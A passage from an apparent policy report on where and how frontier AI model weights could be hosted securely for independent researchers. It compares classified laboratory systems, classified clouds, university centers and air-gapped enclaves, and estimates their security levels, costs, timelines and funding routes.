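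Only the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had usable data. It recorded 657 allegations of improper foreign influence between 2017 and 2024, of which 570 involved China. Most of the scientists accused identified as Asian. Among those accused, serious violations were about equally common across racial groups. This is some evidence that NIH did not pursue Asian scientists on weaker grounds than others, because if it had, fewer of their cases should have turned up serious violations.

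The comparison can't reveal bias in who gets reviewed, though. A scientist who hides a grant may never come under review if the money came from a country that raises no concern, so the data would not include him. GAO also found that race was associated with being investigated even after it adjusted for citizenship and year, but it cautions that such a difference can have causes other than bias, including China's practice of recruiting ethnically Chinese scientists.

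GAO recommended that all five agencies test their safeguards against discrimination. The Energy Department refused, saying it had designed its process to prevent discrimination. GAO examined grants rather than access to laboratories, but a center hosting weights at a national laboratory would depend on the same department's judgment. The center could at least keep its own record of whom it turned away and why.

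### Would nationality limits protect the weights?

The security argument for such limits is that a state has more ways to put pressure on its own citizens, especially those with family at home. It does not assume that most Chinese scientists are spies. The senators say a Chinese law obliges every citizen to help the intelligence services on demand. They also argue that the Energy Department cannot vet so many people properly. Linwei Ding, who stole AI trade secrets from Google, was a Chinese national.

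Wen Ho Lee and Edward Snowden were American citizens, however, and so was Lieber. A state that cannot place its own citizens at a host can recruit somebody else. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a host has 200 users. Of these, 20 are citizens of the four banned countries, each with a 2% chance of working for a state, and the other 180 each have a 0.1% chance. The chance that at least one user works for a state is

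1 − (0.98^20 × 0.999^180) = 44%

Excluding the 20 lowers this to 16%. But if the state then tries harder to recruit the others, and their individual chance rises to 0.3%, the total goes back up to 42%. Nobody knows the real numbers. Recruiting strangers is harder and riskier than using people a state can already pressure, so a ban would probably keep some of its benefit, but the host would still have to control the remaining risk by other means.

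Restricting foreign researchers means losing talent. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than had earned it in the United States. Tilden, who is responsible for catching spies at the laboratories, told Congress that attracting the world's most skilled scientists was crucial to winning the race in AI. He favored access rules based on risk over blanket bans.

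The balance depends on how much of a facility the limit covers. Excluding all Chinese nationals from 17 laboratories, as Cotton and his colleagues asked in January, would remove thousands of people, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI. A limit covering only a weight enclave with 15 users would affect very few. Even there, nationality seems more useful as a reason to examine someone's ties than as the deciding factor, since two-person approval and a cap on outgoing data also work against citizens recruited by a foreign state.

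### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule. Its export controls apply mainly when technology leaves the country, though they can also cover help given to weapons programs within Britain. Britain instead screens people through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme. Foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive technical fields need a certificate before they can get a visa, unless they come from the EU, the United States or a few other exempt countries.

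The EU's dual-use regulation likewise mainly covers technology that leaves the EU. It can also cover technical help to a non-EU resident who is there temporarily, if the help concerns listed items and certain weapons or military uses. In May 2024 the EU's governments issued a non-binding recommendation that universities assess the risks of foreign partnerships without singling out any country.

Britain's scheme is tied to visas, so it doesn't cover many of the people a computing center serves. A researcher who joins an Isambard-AI project from an office abroad needs no visa and never applies for a certificate, so the center would have to screen her itself.

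## Classified laboratory networks and classified cloud regions as hosts

Classified systems seem like the obvious place for frontier weights because they have guards and cleared staff, admit almost no foreign visitors, and have no connection to the public internet. National laboratories run some of these systems. Companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run others, called classified cloud regions, which are groups of data centers reserved for government secrets. Commercial AI models already run on both.

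### OpenAI's models on Venado

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico opened its Venado supercomputer in April 2024. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, less than half as many as Isambard-AI in Bristol. Each chip combines a graphics processor with a central processor. A two-terabyte model would fit in the memory of about 24 of these chips, less than 1% of the machine.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January that it would install OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado and move the machine to a classified network. Scientists from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share Venado. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) adds that the company would work with Microsoft to deploy the models. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised "careful and selective review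 of use cases" and advice from its researchers with security clearances.

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed security, brought the weights of the o3 model to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. The laboratory's two announcements don't mention the briefcases, but the story is plausible because a frontier model fits on a few disks. Carrying the disks by hand also kept the weights off any network an attacker might have been watching.

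Accounts differ on when Venado moved to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said on 28 August that the move had happened "earlier this year" and that Venado was now running o3. Vox dates the move to August and reports that scientists used the model for a wide range of research before then. If Vox is right, OpenAI's weights spent about three months on Venado before it joined the classified network. Vox also describes the laboratory's computers as closed to the wider internet, so Venado may never have been as exposed as an ordinary research supercomputer.

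The laboratory had always planned the move, as Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) explains. The move still cut off some scientific projects that were using the machine. Venado now supports work such as studying how plutonium ages and checking safeguards against biological threats.

Scientists use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses a chatbot. The laboratory's computing director told Vox he was surprised by how quickly people came to depend on it, and in 2026 Los Alamos National Laboratory reported growing use. None of these accounts describes anyone examining o3's activations or altering its weights. Venado is therefore good evidence that a developer will give a laboratory its weights under the right conditions, but much weaker evidence that a laboratory could let visiting researchers run their own code alongside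 those weights.

The model was also no longer OpenAI's newest, because the company had released GPT-5 three weeks before the laboratory announced that o3 was running. A host that receives each model by courier and must approve it before use will probably always be somewhat behind. That would be a serious handicap for researchers who want to examine a model before its release.

In July 2026 NNSA, the nuclear weapons agency that oversees Los Alamos, unveiled plans for two supercomputers there, Mission and Vision (NNSA 2026). Vox reports that one is for weapons research and the other is for less sensitive science, partly to make up for Venado's move out of open science. The science machine would suit outside researchers better. But OpenAI may not agree to deliver its weights to a machine that stays open, because it already knew Venado was leaving open science when it delivered them there.

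### Classified cloud regions

In a classified cloud region, a government agency rents computing from a company. The region has its own buildings and network, and the company's staff there hold clearances. Amazon opened the first large one for the CIA in 2014, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle now offer similar services. In May 2024, Microsoft put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated top-secret cloud for American intelligence agencies, a year before briefcases carrying OpenAI model weights reached Los Alamos.

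#### What the accreditations require

The Pentagon sorts cloud systems by "impact level", a Defense Information Systems Agency scheme described in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Impact Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. Impact Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). RAND's security levels are a separate scale, so Impact Level 6 is not a step above SL5.

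For a cloud region to qualify for Impact Level 6, the provider must keep it separate from its ordinary cloud and connect it to the military's Secret network instead of the internet. The buildings need approval for classified work, and the people who run the systems must be American citizens with clearances. Before an agency may use the region, government assessors check its security controls, which come from the high baseline for federal cloud services and from CNSSI 1253, the government's rules for national security systems.

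Top-secret cloud regions follow the intelligence agencies' process. The equipment sits in rooms built to ICD 705, the SCIF standard that the SL5 draft borrows. Staff need Top Secret clearances, and some must take a polygraph. A government official then examines the remaining risks and decides whether to accept them. This government review is an advantage over the SL5 draft, under which a company's own security chief certifies the rooms.

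Classified computing is becoming easier to rent. In June 2026 Amazon opened a Secret cloud for companies' own classified work (Konkel 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). A month later the cloud company CoreWeave and the defense contractor Leidos announced an AI cloud inside data centers accredited as SCIFs (Constantin 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*). A university laboratory that already does classified work might eventually rent space in one of these clouds instead of building its own.

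#### Which models run there

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Some of the companies were still finalizing details, and Breaking Defense found no availability dates for their models.

An agreement can come well before a working system. When OpenAI signed its own deal for classified work in February, its models were not yet on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* (2026). By September, military users of Maven, Palantir's analysis and targeting system, had newer versions of ChatGPT as well as xAI's Grok, according to the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, who did not specify the versions (Vincent, *DOD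 poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The May agreement makes it likely that Google's models were there too, but it doesn't prove that they were running.

The terms in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) limit the Pentagon's control over these models. The models run only in the cloud, OpenAI controls the safety software around them, and its cleared engineers help with the deployment. OpenAI does not supply versions without safeguards. Safety researchers often want such versions to study what a model can do once someone has trained its safeguards away. A developer would have to write a quite different contract before researchers could use its model in a classified region for white-box work.

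### Four hosts compared

The security levels in the table are estimates that assume each host puts the weights on its existing systems rather than building a special enclave for them.

| | Classified laboratory system | Classified cloud region | Unclassified laboratory system | University center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | No connection to the public internet | No connection to the public internet; agencies connect over their own networks | Serves remote users over the internet | Serves remote users over the internet |
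| Staff vetting | Government clearances | Government clearances | Some staff hold clearances | Ordinary hiring checks |
| Accelerators | 2,560 on Venado; more than 40,000 on El Capitan at Livermore | Rarely public; the provider can add more | More than 37,000 on Frontier at Oak Ridge | 5,448 on Isambard-AI; far fewer at most centers |
| Who may enter | Cleared people whose work requires it | Cleared people whose work requires it | Approved scientists, many from abroad | Approved researchers and students, many from abroad |
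| Independence from developers | Fairly high, though OpenAI reviews some uses of Venado | Low, because providers invest in or compete with developers | High | High |
| Independence from government | Low | Low | Low to moderate | High |
| Likely RAND level | SL3, with parts of SL4 | SL3, with parts of SL4 | Between SL2 and SL3 | About SL2 if it meets NIST's overlay |

Classified hosts could reach SL3 more easily than other hosts because they already have the isolated networks and device-free rooms where RAND lets people work freely with weights at that level. Their guards and clearances also meet some SL4 requirements. But SL4 also requires hardware that protects the weights while the model runs and a cap on outgoing data, and the rules for classified systems do not automatically require either.

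Computing power is less of a constraint than it seems, since El Capitan is one of the fastest computers in the world. But the government bought it to simulate nuclear weapons, so outside researchers would have to compete with that work for time.

The cloud regions are the least like the neutral host that David Bau proposed for research on model internals. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Google makes its own models. Any of them might hesitate to give free access to its data center to researchers who could embarrass a business partner. A rival developer might hesitate even more to send its weights there.

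Dependence on the government is a problem for both kinds of classified host, as Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows. Its Claude models were already running on classified networks when the company insisted on contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, rejected the terms and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In June, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). By September, with the dispute still in court, the military had moved about 90% of its classified work to other companies' models, Michael told Vincent and other reporters.

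A team studying Claude's internals on one of those networks could have lost its model midway, for reasons unrelated to research or security. The government might also prefer not to publicize flaws in a model its forces use. A university center faces much less such pressure, although it may depend on federal grants.

### Leaks from classified systems

Cleared insiders have taken more data from classified systems than a frontier model contains. The clearest case is Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the CIA unit that built hacking tools. In April 2016, after the agency removed some of his administrator rights, he used a session he had kept open to restore them. He then copied a backup of the unit's tools, returned the system to its earlier state and deleted log files. The CIA discovered the theft when WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. Schulte is serving 40 years in prison.

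A CIA review later that year estimated the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The upper figure equals 17 two-terabyte models, and the lower is close to the size of a compressed copy of one model. The range is wide because the system did not record users' activity well enough to show what had been taken. Staff had shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. The reviewers admitted that if Schulte had secretly given the tools to a foreign state, the agency might still not have known.

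Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took secret material home for about 20 years before the FBI arrested him in 2016. Agents seized about 50 terabytes of data, though it is unclear how much of it was classified. Prosecutors did not show that he had passed any of it on. Like Wen Ho Lee at Los Alamos, Martin had a clearance and bypassed security controls from the inside.

Outsiders have reached classified networks too. In 2008, malware that a foreign intelligence service had put on a USB drive got into the US military's classified systems after someone plugged the drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. An air gap stops network connections, but people still carry data across it. By 2021, the security company ESET had counted 17 publicly known sets of malware designed to attack air-gapped systems, and all used USB drives.

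Venado's users mostly type questions, but visiting researchers would bring in new prompts and programs every week and take results out, so more data would cross this boundary. A host could send incoming files through a screening station and use one-way links, as careful classified sites do, but the SL5 draft says a sophisticated attacker can get past the best screening now available.

Despite these failures, classified systems may still be harder to steal from than open ones. Hundreds of thousands of people have used American classified networks over the decades, and the public has learned of only a small number of large thefts. The government also tightened its rules on removable drives after 2008 and again after later leaks. But nobody outside the government knows how many thefts went undiscovered, and Schulte's would probably have been one of them if he hadn't leaked what he took. A classified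 host needs controls that still work against a trusted employee who knows the system well.

### What Impact Level 6 does not cover

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats Impact Level 6 as a starting point. Later versions will map the Pentagon's requirements to SL5 in detail. The current draft already goes beyond those requirements with weight enclaves, a cap on outgoing data and requirements for accelerators.

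The additions reflect a difference between secret documents and weights. Classification rules govern who may read a document, and a person with the right clearance and a reason to see it can usually open it. Researchers need to run the model and examine what happens inside it, but nobody needs to read the weights file, so a host can forbid everyone to open it without stopping their work. A classified network that stores the weights in an ordinary shared folder gives up that advantage.

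A classified host that adopted the SL5 draft's additions would be more secure than a private company following the same draft, because the government would do the vetting and inspect the building. It would probably be the best-protected research host possible today. It still wouldn't reach SL5, because current accelerators lack the protection against physical attack that the draft requires.

Los Alamos would also have to protect its own secrets, because a visitor's experiment on Venado would run unfamiliar code on a machine that holds nuclear weapons data. The laboratory would probably refuse or insist on separate hardware. A small classified system that held only the model would be safer for both the weights and the weapons data, and it would need only a few dozen accelerators to serve one research team.

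### What researchers would give up

Most people who study AI models at universities could not use a classified host. Nearly all foreign nationals are ineligible for American clearances, which excludes a large share of the field's best researchers, including many who have spent their whole careers in the United States. American citizens need a government agency or contractor to sponsor them for a particular job, and the investigation can outlast a research grant.

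Several universities, including Harvard and Stanford, do not allow classified research on campus, so their staff would have to work elsewhere. A doctoral student would also take a considerable risk by basing a thesis on results that an official might not release.

Everything written from work on a classified system needs review before publication. Even Los Alamos's press release about o3 has the kind of release number that the laboratory gives to documents cleared for the public. Review would probably be fairly quick for a paper on how a model represents grammar, but a paper on how the model plans a cyberattack, or how much it knows about nerve agents, might wait for months or never appear. Results of the second kind are often the ones that outside oversight is meant to produce.

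Replication would be even harder on a classified host than on an unclassified one, because a skeptical group in Toronto or Zurich could not apply to repeat the experiment there.

Secure government systems can also be frustrating to work on. One official, describing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official complained of being unable to build agents on the platform or connect other programs to its models. But this is one person's experience, and the War Department counted hundreds of thousands of agents that users had deployed in the platform's first five months. Researchers who write and change code all day would feel such restrictions more than most people, and a classified network is unlikely to have fewer.

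### Cleared academics

The government could clear a small group of academics to do the work, as it has with JASON, a few dozen scientists, mostly university professors, who have advised it on defense and other technical problems since about 1960. JASON's members keep their university posts and do much of their work together in the summer. A similar panel could spend several weeks a year with a developer's newest model at a classified site.

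This would suit questions that have to stay partly secret anyway, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. A panel of 15 or 20 people would fit easily within RAND's limit of 50 with direct access. The members could publish a general conclusion, such as whether a developer's safety claims held up, and leave the details in a classified annex.

A panel, though, would be a poor substitute for an open research community. New methods in this field often come from doctoral students, but JASON consists mainly of established scientists. The sponsoring agency would choose many of the questions and could end the contract if it disliked the answers. The Pentagon dropped its long-standing contract with JASON in 2019, and the group survived because the nuclear weapons agency took over as sponsor.

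### An air-gapped site without classified data

A site can have guards, shielded rooms and no outside connection without holding any government secrets. The SL5 draft describes essentially this kind of facility. If Vox's dates are right, Venado was in a roughly similar position for a few months in 2025, when it held OpenAI's weights but was not connected to the classified network.

Such a site could admit foreign researchers after vetting each one. Reviewers would check outgoing results for pieces of the weights and for the developer's trade secrets, but no official would have to decide whether a finding was classified. Researchers could visit for a few weeks and publish under an agreed procedure with a deadline. An independent organization could run the site, which would protect research from disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

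Private vetting would be the site's weakest point, and a foreign service could more easily place someone there than at Los Alamos. The site would therefore depend more on two-person approval and a tight cap on outgoing data. The university would also have to refuse to add a remote connection when users complained about having to travel.

A national laboratory could run a site like this on its own grounds, separate from both its open supercomputers and its weapons network. It already has guards and a counterintelligence office, and it could screen visitors under the Energy Department's existing rules for foreign nationals. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia would be awkward choices because of the nationality ban at weapons sites. Oak Ridge or Argonne would have more freedom, but the site would still depend on the government for its budget and permission to operate.

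## What an upgrade would cost and how long it would take

A small air-gapped site for one research team would cost far more to staff than to build. The model fits in a few racks, and builders already make secure rooms for government contractors, but the site would need enough trustworthy staff for as long as it held the weights. Published prices cover only some of these costs, so any estimate must rely on assumptions for the rest.

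### Prices for the parts

Secure rooms have the clearest prices. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot for a SCIF, the kind of room the SL5 draft requires. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts large SCIFs at around $500 per square foot and says smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. Small rooms cost more per square foot because they need the same certified door, alarm system and project management as large ones. *The top factors and applications that increase the price*, from the SCIF builder Adamo Security, says that halving a 600-square-foot room does not halve its price.

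An older government formula breaks the cost down further. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts with the cost of an ordinary office and adds a percentage for each feature. For a small, radio-shielded room in the United States under a high threat of technical spying, the additions are

construction: 60% for small size + 100% for shielding + 10% for labor = 170%

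security oversight: 40% for small size + 90% for the threat + 20% for shielding = 150%

The oversight money pays for people to watch the builders so that none of them hides a listening device in a wall. The room costs 4.2 times as much as the office. A DOE cost table lists an ordinary computer center at about $322 in 2023, apparently per square foot. Multiplying that by 4.2 gives about $1,350, somewhat above the trade figures. The Army guidance expired in 2014, so this is only a rough check.

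When it prices a replacement building, the Pentagon's pricing guide, DoD (2026), adds 9% for planning and design and 5% for contingencies, about 14% in total. Its prices for new construction exclude cybersecurity and the installation of intrusion alarms, so a quoted price per square foot may not cover everything needed to secure a room.

Background investigations are cheap by comparison. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts them for other federal agencies. DCSA's *Billing Rates & Resources* lists fiscal 2026 prices of $338 for the lightest investigation and $735 for the next tier, or $794 with priority service. DCSA charges $91.80 per person per year for continuous vetting, and DCSA (2025) planned to keep its existing rates for fiscal 2027. A Top Secret investigation costs considerably more, but even at an assumed $10,000, the fee would be less than the cost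 of the wait. If an employee costs $200,000 a year and has no other work to do during a nine-month wait for a clearance, the host loses $150,000.

Isambard-AI's £225 million budget gives a rough price for the computers. Divided among its 5,448 processors, the budget comes to about £41,000 each (about $54,000 at an assumed exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound), including a share of the building, network and storage.

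The SL5 draft requires shielded racks and paired network encryptors but gives no prices for them. A host that stays in one building would not need the encryptors, because the draft requires them only on links between buildings. A second site would require a pair at each end of the link. At an assumed $50,000 apiece, the four encryptors would cost $200,000, much less than the second secure room.

### One enclave at three levels

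Suppose a host wants to run one two-terabyte model for a small group of researchers. The weights fill the memory of about 24 processors like Isambard-AI's. Several researchers need to work at once, and their experiments also take up memory, so the host buys 48 to 96 processors. It puts them in a 2,500-square-foot secure room with space for visitors' terminals and for screening incoming data.

The room costs $350 to $500 per square foot at SL3, $1,000 to $1,350 at SL4 and $1,350 to $2,000 at SL5, plus 14% for planning and contingencies. The figures for security equipment are assumptions. At SL3 they include the cost of setting up to meet SP 800-171, the federal contractor rules. A university that already has a campus enclave for controlled data has paid part of that cost.

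Staffing follows RAND's minimums for a security team, with a few people added to review researchers' code:

- At SL3, 28 people cost $150,000 to $200,000 each, including benefits and overheads.
- At SL4, 110 people cost $175,000 to $250,000 each.
- At SL5, 140 people cost $200,000 to $300,000 each. They include the 26 needed to staff custodian, monitoring and guard posts around the clock.

The first two levels assume that the room opens only during working hours and that the host's existing guards protect it at night.

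| Cost in millions of dollars | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 rules with current chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and servers | 3–5 | 3–5 | 3–5 |
| Secure room | 1–1.5 | 3–4 | 4–6 |
| Security equipment and software | 1–3 | 5–15 | 10–30 |
| Half a year of staff costs before opening | 2–3 | 10–14 | 14–21 |
| Total before opening | 7–12.5 | 21–38 | 31–62 |
| Staff, per year | 4–6 | 19–28 | 28–42 |
| Testing, repairs, power and replacement hardware, per year | 1–3 | 3–8 | 6–15 |
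| Total per year | 5–9 | 22–36 | 34–57 |

The spending in the last column would cover the building and the people but would not achieve SL5, because current accelerators lack the protections that the SL5 draft requires. Chip makers and their largest customers would have to pay to develop better ones, which a host buying 96 chips could not afford to do.

Isambard-AI cost about $293 million at the same exchange rate. Building the SL3 enclave would cost 2% to 4% of that, and building the SL4 enclave 7% to 13%, so a university that can afford a national supercomputer can afford to build either one. But building the SL4 enclave and running it for five years would cost $131 million to $218 million, which is 45% to 75% of what Isambard-AI cost to build. The enclave would protect a machine about one-seventieth the size of Isambard-AI.

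The cost per researcher is also high. With 15 users, the SL4 enclave would cost roughly $1.5 million to $2.4 million per user each year. With 50 users, the most RAND would allow direct access at SL3, it would cost $440,000 to $720,000 per user. The same money might do more for AI safety as grants for work on open models.

The size of the security team affects these totals most. RAND wrote its staffing minimums for AI companies, which have far larger networks to defend than one room, and a national laboratory already employs many of the people needed. If 50 staff were enough at SL4, the yearly cost would fall to between $12 million and $21 million. A ten-terabyte model would raise costs because it would need five times as many processors, at $13 million to $26 million. At SL3, the computers would then cost more than everything else in the setup budget combined.

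### How long each step takes

*Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) and Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)* (Cofer and Rau, 2022) divides a US Navy secure-room project into planning, design, construction and accreditation. Most of this work has to happen in order, because a room must be built before anyone can inspect it, but other steps can run at the same time.

| Step | Time | Can it overlap with other steps? | Does more money help? |
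|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and design | 6–12 months (assumed) | Hiring can begin | Somewhat |
| Construction | 9–15 months (assumed) | Yes, with hiring, vetting and software work | Yes, for instance with prefabricated rooms |
| Accreditation | 6–18 months | Design reviews can start early | Very little |
| Hiring and vetting | About a year (assumed) | Yes, with design and construction | Somewhat for hiring, little for vetting |
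| Buying current accelerators | 6–12 months (assumed) | Yes, with construction | Yes |
| New accelerator security features | Several years | Yes, but a single host does not control them | Only for the largest customers |

The accreditation time comes from Plante Moran. Adding the first three rows gives 21 to 45 months, so a host that began in January 2027 would open between October 2028 and October 2030. The earlier date assumes that nothing goes wrong. In early 2025, Area Development warned that the 12 to 18 months it estimated for accreditation could double as agencies adopted a new version of the SCIF standard. Plante Moran still estimated 6 to 18 months in May 2026, so the delays may not have become widespread.

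A private host following the SL5 draft could certify its own room instead of waiting for the government to do it. That might save a year, but nobody outside the host would inspect the room.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, and that SL5 would take at least five years and need government support. A company starting now would therefore reach SL5 no earlier than the end of 2031. A university would start with weaker security than a company, but would have much less to secure.

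The SL5 Task Force is more hopeful. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets a goal that by 2028 or 2029, developers should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. To meet that date, work on buildings, hardware and staff programs has to start now.

Accelerators are the hardest part of this schedule. Designers must include the security features before tapeout, when they send the finished chip design to the factory. A customer who asks later has to wait for a later generation. The task force says it is an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. Universities and laboratories might have some influence if they asked for the same features as the large AI developers do, but any one of them alone has almost no bargaining power with a chip maker.

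The date also depends on what the facility is for. RAND thinks builders could start on SL5 data centers now, but the fixed software in those data centers rules out new experiments on a model's internals. The five-year estimate is therefore probably the better guide for a research host.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that closing the gaps in weight security will take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and facilities, but that developers could make some improvements relatively quickly with coordinated effort. Within months, a host could separate the model from its main machine and cap outgoing data. It would be a mistake to postpone those measures until a secure building is ready.

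### Four routes for a host

The most obvious route is to retrofit an existing supercomputer. The host already has the processors, power and cooling, but almost everything else has to change. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 security experts, argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way. Comer and Young (2026), who designed a data center to resist a state, similarly say in their *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* slides that adding controls to a general-purpose design has "limited upside."

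Retrofitting an existing supercomputer also wastes most of it. A two-terabyte model fits on 24 processors, less than half of 1% of Isambard-AI, but all the machine's other users would have to accept the same strict rules or leave. Retrofitting a building is more promising, because an old machine room may already have thick walls and a good power supply.

The second route, which the cost estimate describes, is a separate enclave beside the existing center. The enclave can share power, cooling and some guards with the main machine, and researchers can test their code on open models in the existing center before submitting it. Comer and Young removed every feature their data center could do without. Their design tolerates delays, has no network connection, keeps few people on site and runs fixed software. Researchers could accept much of this, since an experiment can usually wait until morning.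 But they could not accept fixed software, so a research enclave has to spend more on code review than Comer and Young's design would.

The quickest way to get a secure room is to rent space in a facility the government has already cleared. Plante Moran describes growing demand for shared SCIFs that companies can lease or use by subscription. Area Development cautions that providers are few, prices tend to be high, and some agencies forbid contractors to rent. That last restriction might not apply to a model that contains no government secrets. At SL4, renting would save $3 million to $4 million in construction and perhaps a year of accreditation, but the room is one of the smaller items in the budget, and the host would still need nearly all the staff. Many rented rooms are offices, which may lack the power and cooling for dozens of accelerators. The landlord's employees would also be a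 new group of insiders.

A host could instead upgrade only to SL3 and take only older models, which would let it start within about a year at SL3 prices. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) explains that once a company has shown that an AI capability is possible, others can usually reproduce it more and more cheaply. Suppose a model cost $200 million to train and the cost of matching it halves every eight months, in line with past progress in algorithms. After two years, an attacker could train an equivalent for $25 million, so a state would gain much less from an expensive operation to steal the original.

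Sytsma's framework also implies that as costs fall, more actors will find a capability worth acquiring. An older model may therefore attract fewer top-priority state operations but more criminals and smaller states. That is closer to the threat SL3 is meant for, so SL3 suits older models reasonably well, except those that stay dangerous however old they get.

The separate enclave looks like the best choice for a host that needs the newest models. It could open at SL3 in a room built to the SL4 standard. Building the room to that standard would add about $2 million to $2.5 million upfront but avoid rebuilding it later.

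### Who would pay

A university is unlikely to spend $20 million on an enclave that may stay empty, but a developer is unlikely to promise its weights to a university without one. Plante Moran describes the same problem among small defense contractors, which can't win classified work without a secure room and can't justify the room without the work.

Even after the enclave opens, the host has little financial reason to protect the weights well. Suppose an extra security measure costs $30 million and lowers the chance of theft from 15% to 10%. If a theft would cost the developer $400 million, the measure saves the developer an expected $20 million, so the developer will not buy it. But if the theft would cost society $2 billion, the measure saves the public an expected $100 million and is worth paying for. A university has even less at stake than the developer, because it does not own the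 weights and may, like Bristol, cap its liability.

The developer could cover the host's costs, and an SL4 enclave would be a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing. But the host would then depend on the company whose model it was meant to study independently. A contract that guaranteed several years of funding in advance would reduce this dependence.

#### A national program

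The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has published the most ambitious plan for public funding. It proposes a "national AI security sprint" of two to three years, led from the White House, to make SL5 available to companies and agencies if they need it. The program would develop better hardware, software and staff screening, and the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter to test them.

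The plan would develop facilities in three stages. Officials would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible and whether any existing government or commercial sites are worth retrofitting. The Defense or Energy Department would then sponsor small pilot facilities that run finished models but do not train new ones. Finally, the government would own full-scale sites and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does the national laboratories. The institute estimates that this last stage would cost tens of billions of dollars.

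Only the pilots resemble a facility that would host research. At the estimate's SL5 prices, $10 billion would build 30 to 50 enclaves and run them for five years, so outside researchers would not need the full program. The pilots would mainly test security technology and serve government clients, and scientists would have to ask for a share of them early, before the designers decided what kinds of code could run there.

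One objection is that government ownership does not guarantee safety. IAPS, which supports public investment, acknowledges that foreign actors often breach even high-security government systems. Another objection, based on Sytsma's argument, is that if rivals can soon reproduce a capability cheaply, a facility costing billions protects each model's lead for only a limited time. The plan's defenders can answer that a few months' lead may matter a great deal in a military crisis, and that the same building can protect the next model.

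#### What only a government can supply

Gekker and colleagues argue more narrowly that a private organization could not reach SL5 even with unlimited money, because it cannot run counterintelligence against foreign spies, operate a site with the legal protections of a classified one, or test its defenses with secret hacking tools. They suggest starting with the Energy Department's laboratories, since these already protect nuclear materials. The government could share the costs through grants, tax incentives or promises to buy from secure suppliers. Contracts for similar partnerships often run longer than 20 years, which would suit a host better than a three-year research grant.

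Some of the authors could profit from this advice. Gekker and two colleagues work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI developers and governments. The two colleagues co-founded the company and own shares in it. They disclose that the recommended partnerships could expand Irregular's market. Another author helped found a start-up that sells tools for monitoring AI agents. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked whether the method or the recommendations favored these companies.

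That kind of review probably catches a recommendation with no evidence behind it, but it can't determine how much weight to give an expert's guess. A panel of experts ranked the priorities, while individual authors wrote the detailed analysis, including the five-year estimate for SL5. The panel ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance but did not place them among the ten most cost-effective priorities. The cost-effectiveness ranking counted difficulty and coordination as well as money.

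The supporting sources are also less independent than they look. The Institute for Progress proposal describes RAND's 2024 report on weights as its authors' own work, and two of that report's authors also worked with Gekker. Brass-Gershovich, who wrote for RAND about stolen algorithms, co-wrote both the Gekker and IAPS papers. These people know the subject well, but their agreement should count as roughly one opinion rather than four.

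Public funding usually comes with rules, and those could hurt smaller hosts. RAND warns in a report on security regulation that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms, and universities might face similar barriers. If the government required SL4 of every host, perhaps only the national laboratories and large cloud companies could afford to apply, and researchers would lose the hosts that are most independent of government and industry.

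A government could help without owning the site or setting one rule for everyone. It could vet the 20 or so people who can copy the weights, which would cost about $200,000, assuming $10,000 per person. It could also lend a team of its hackers for a few weeks a year. A university cannot buy either service on the open market, and the government could provide both without choosing the research.
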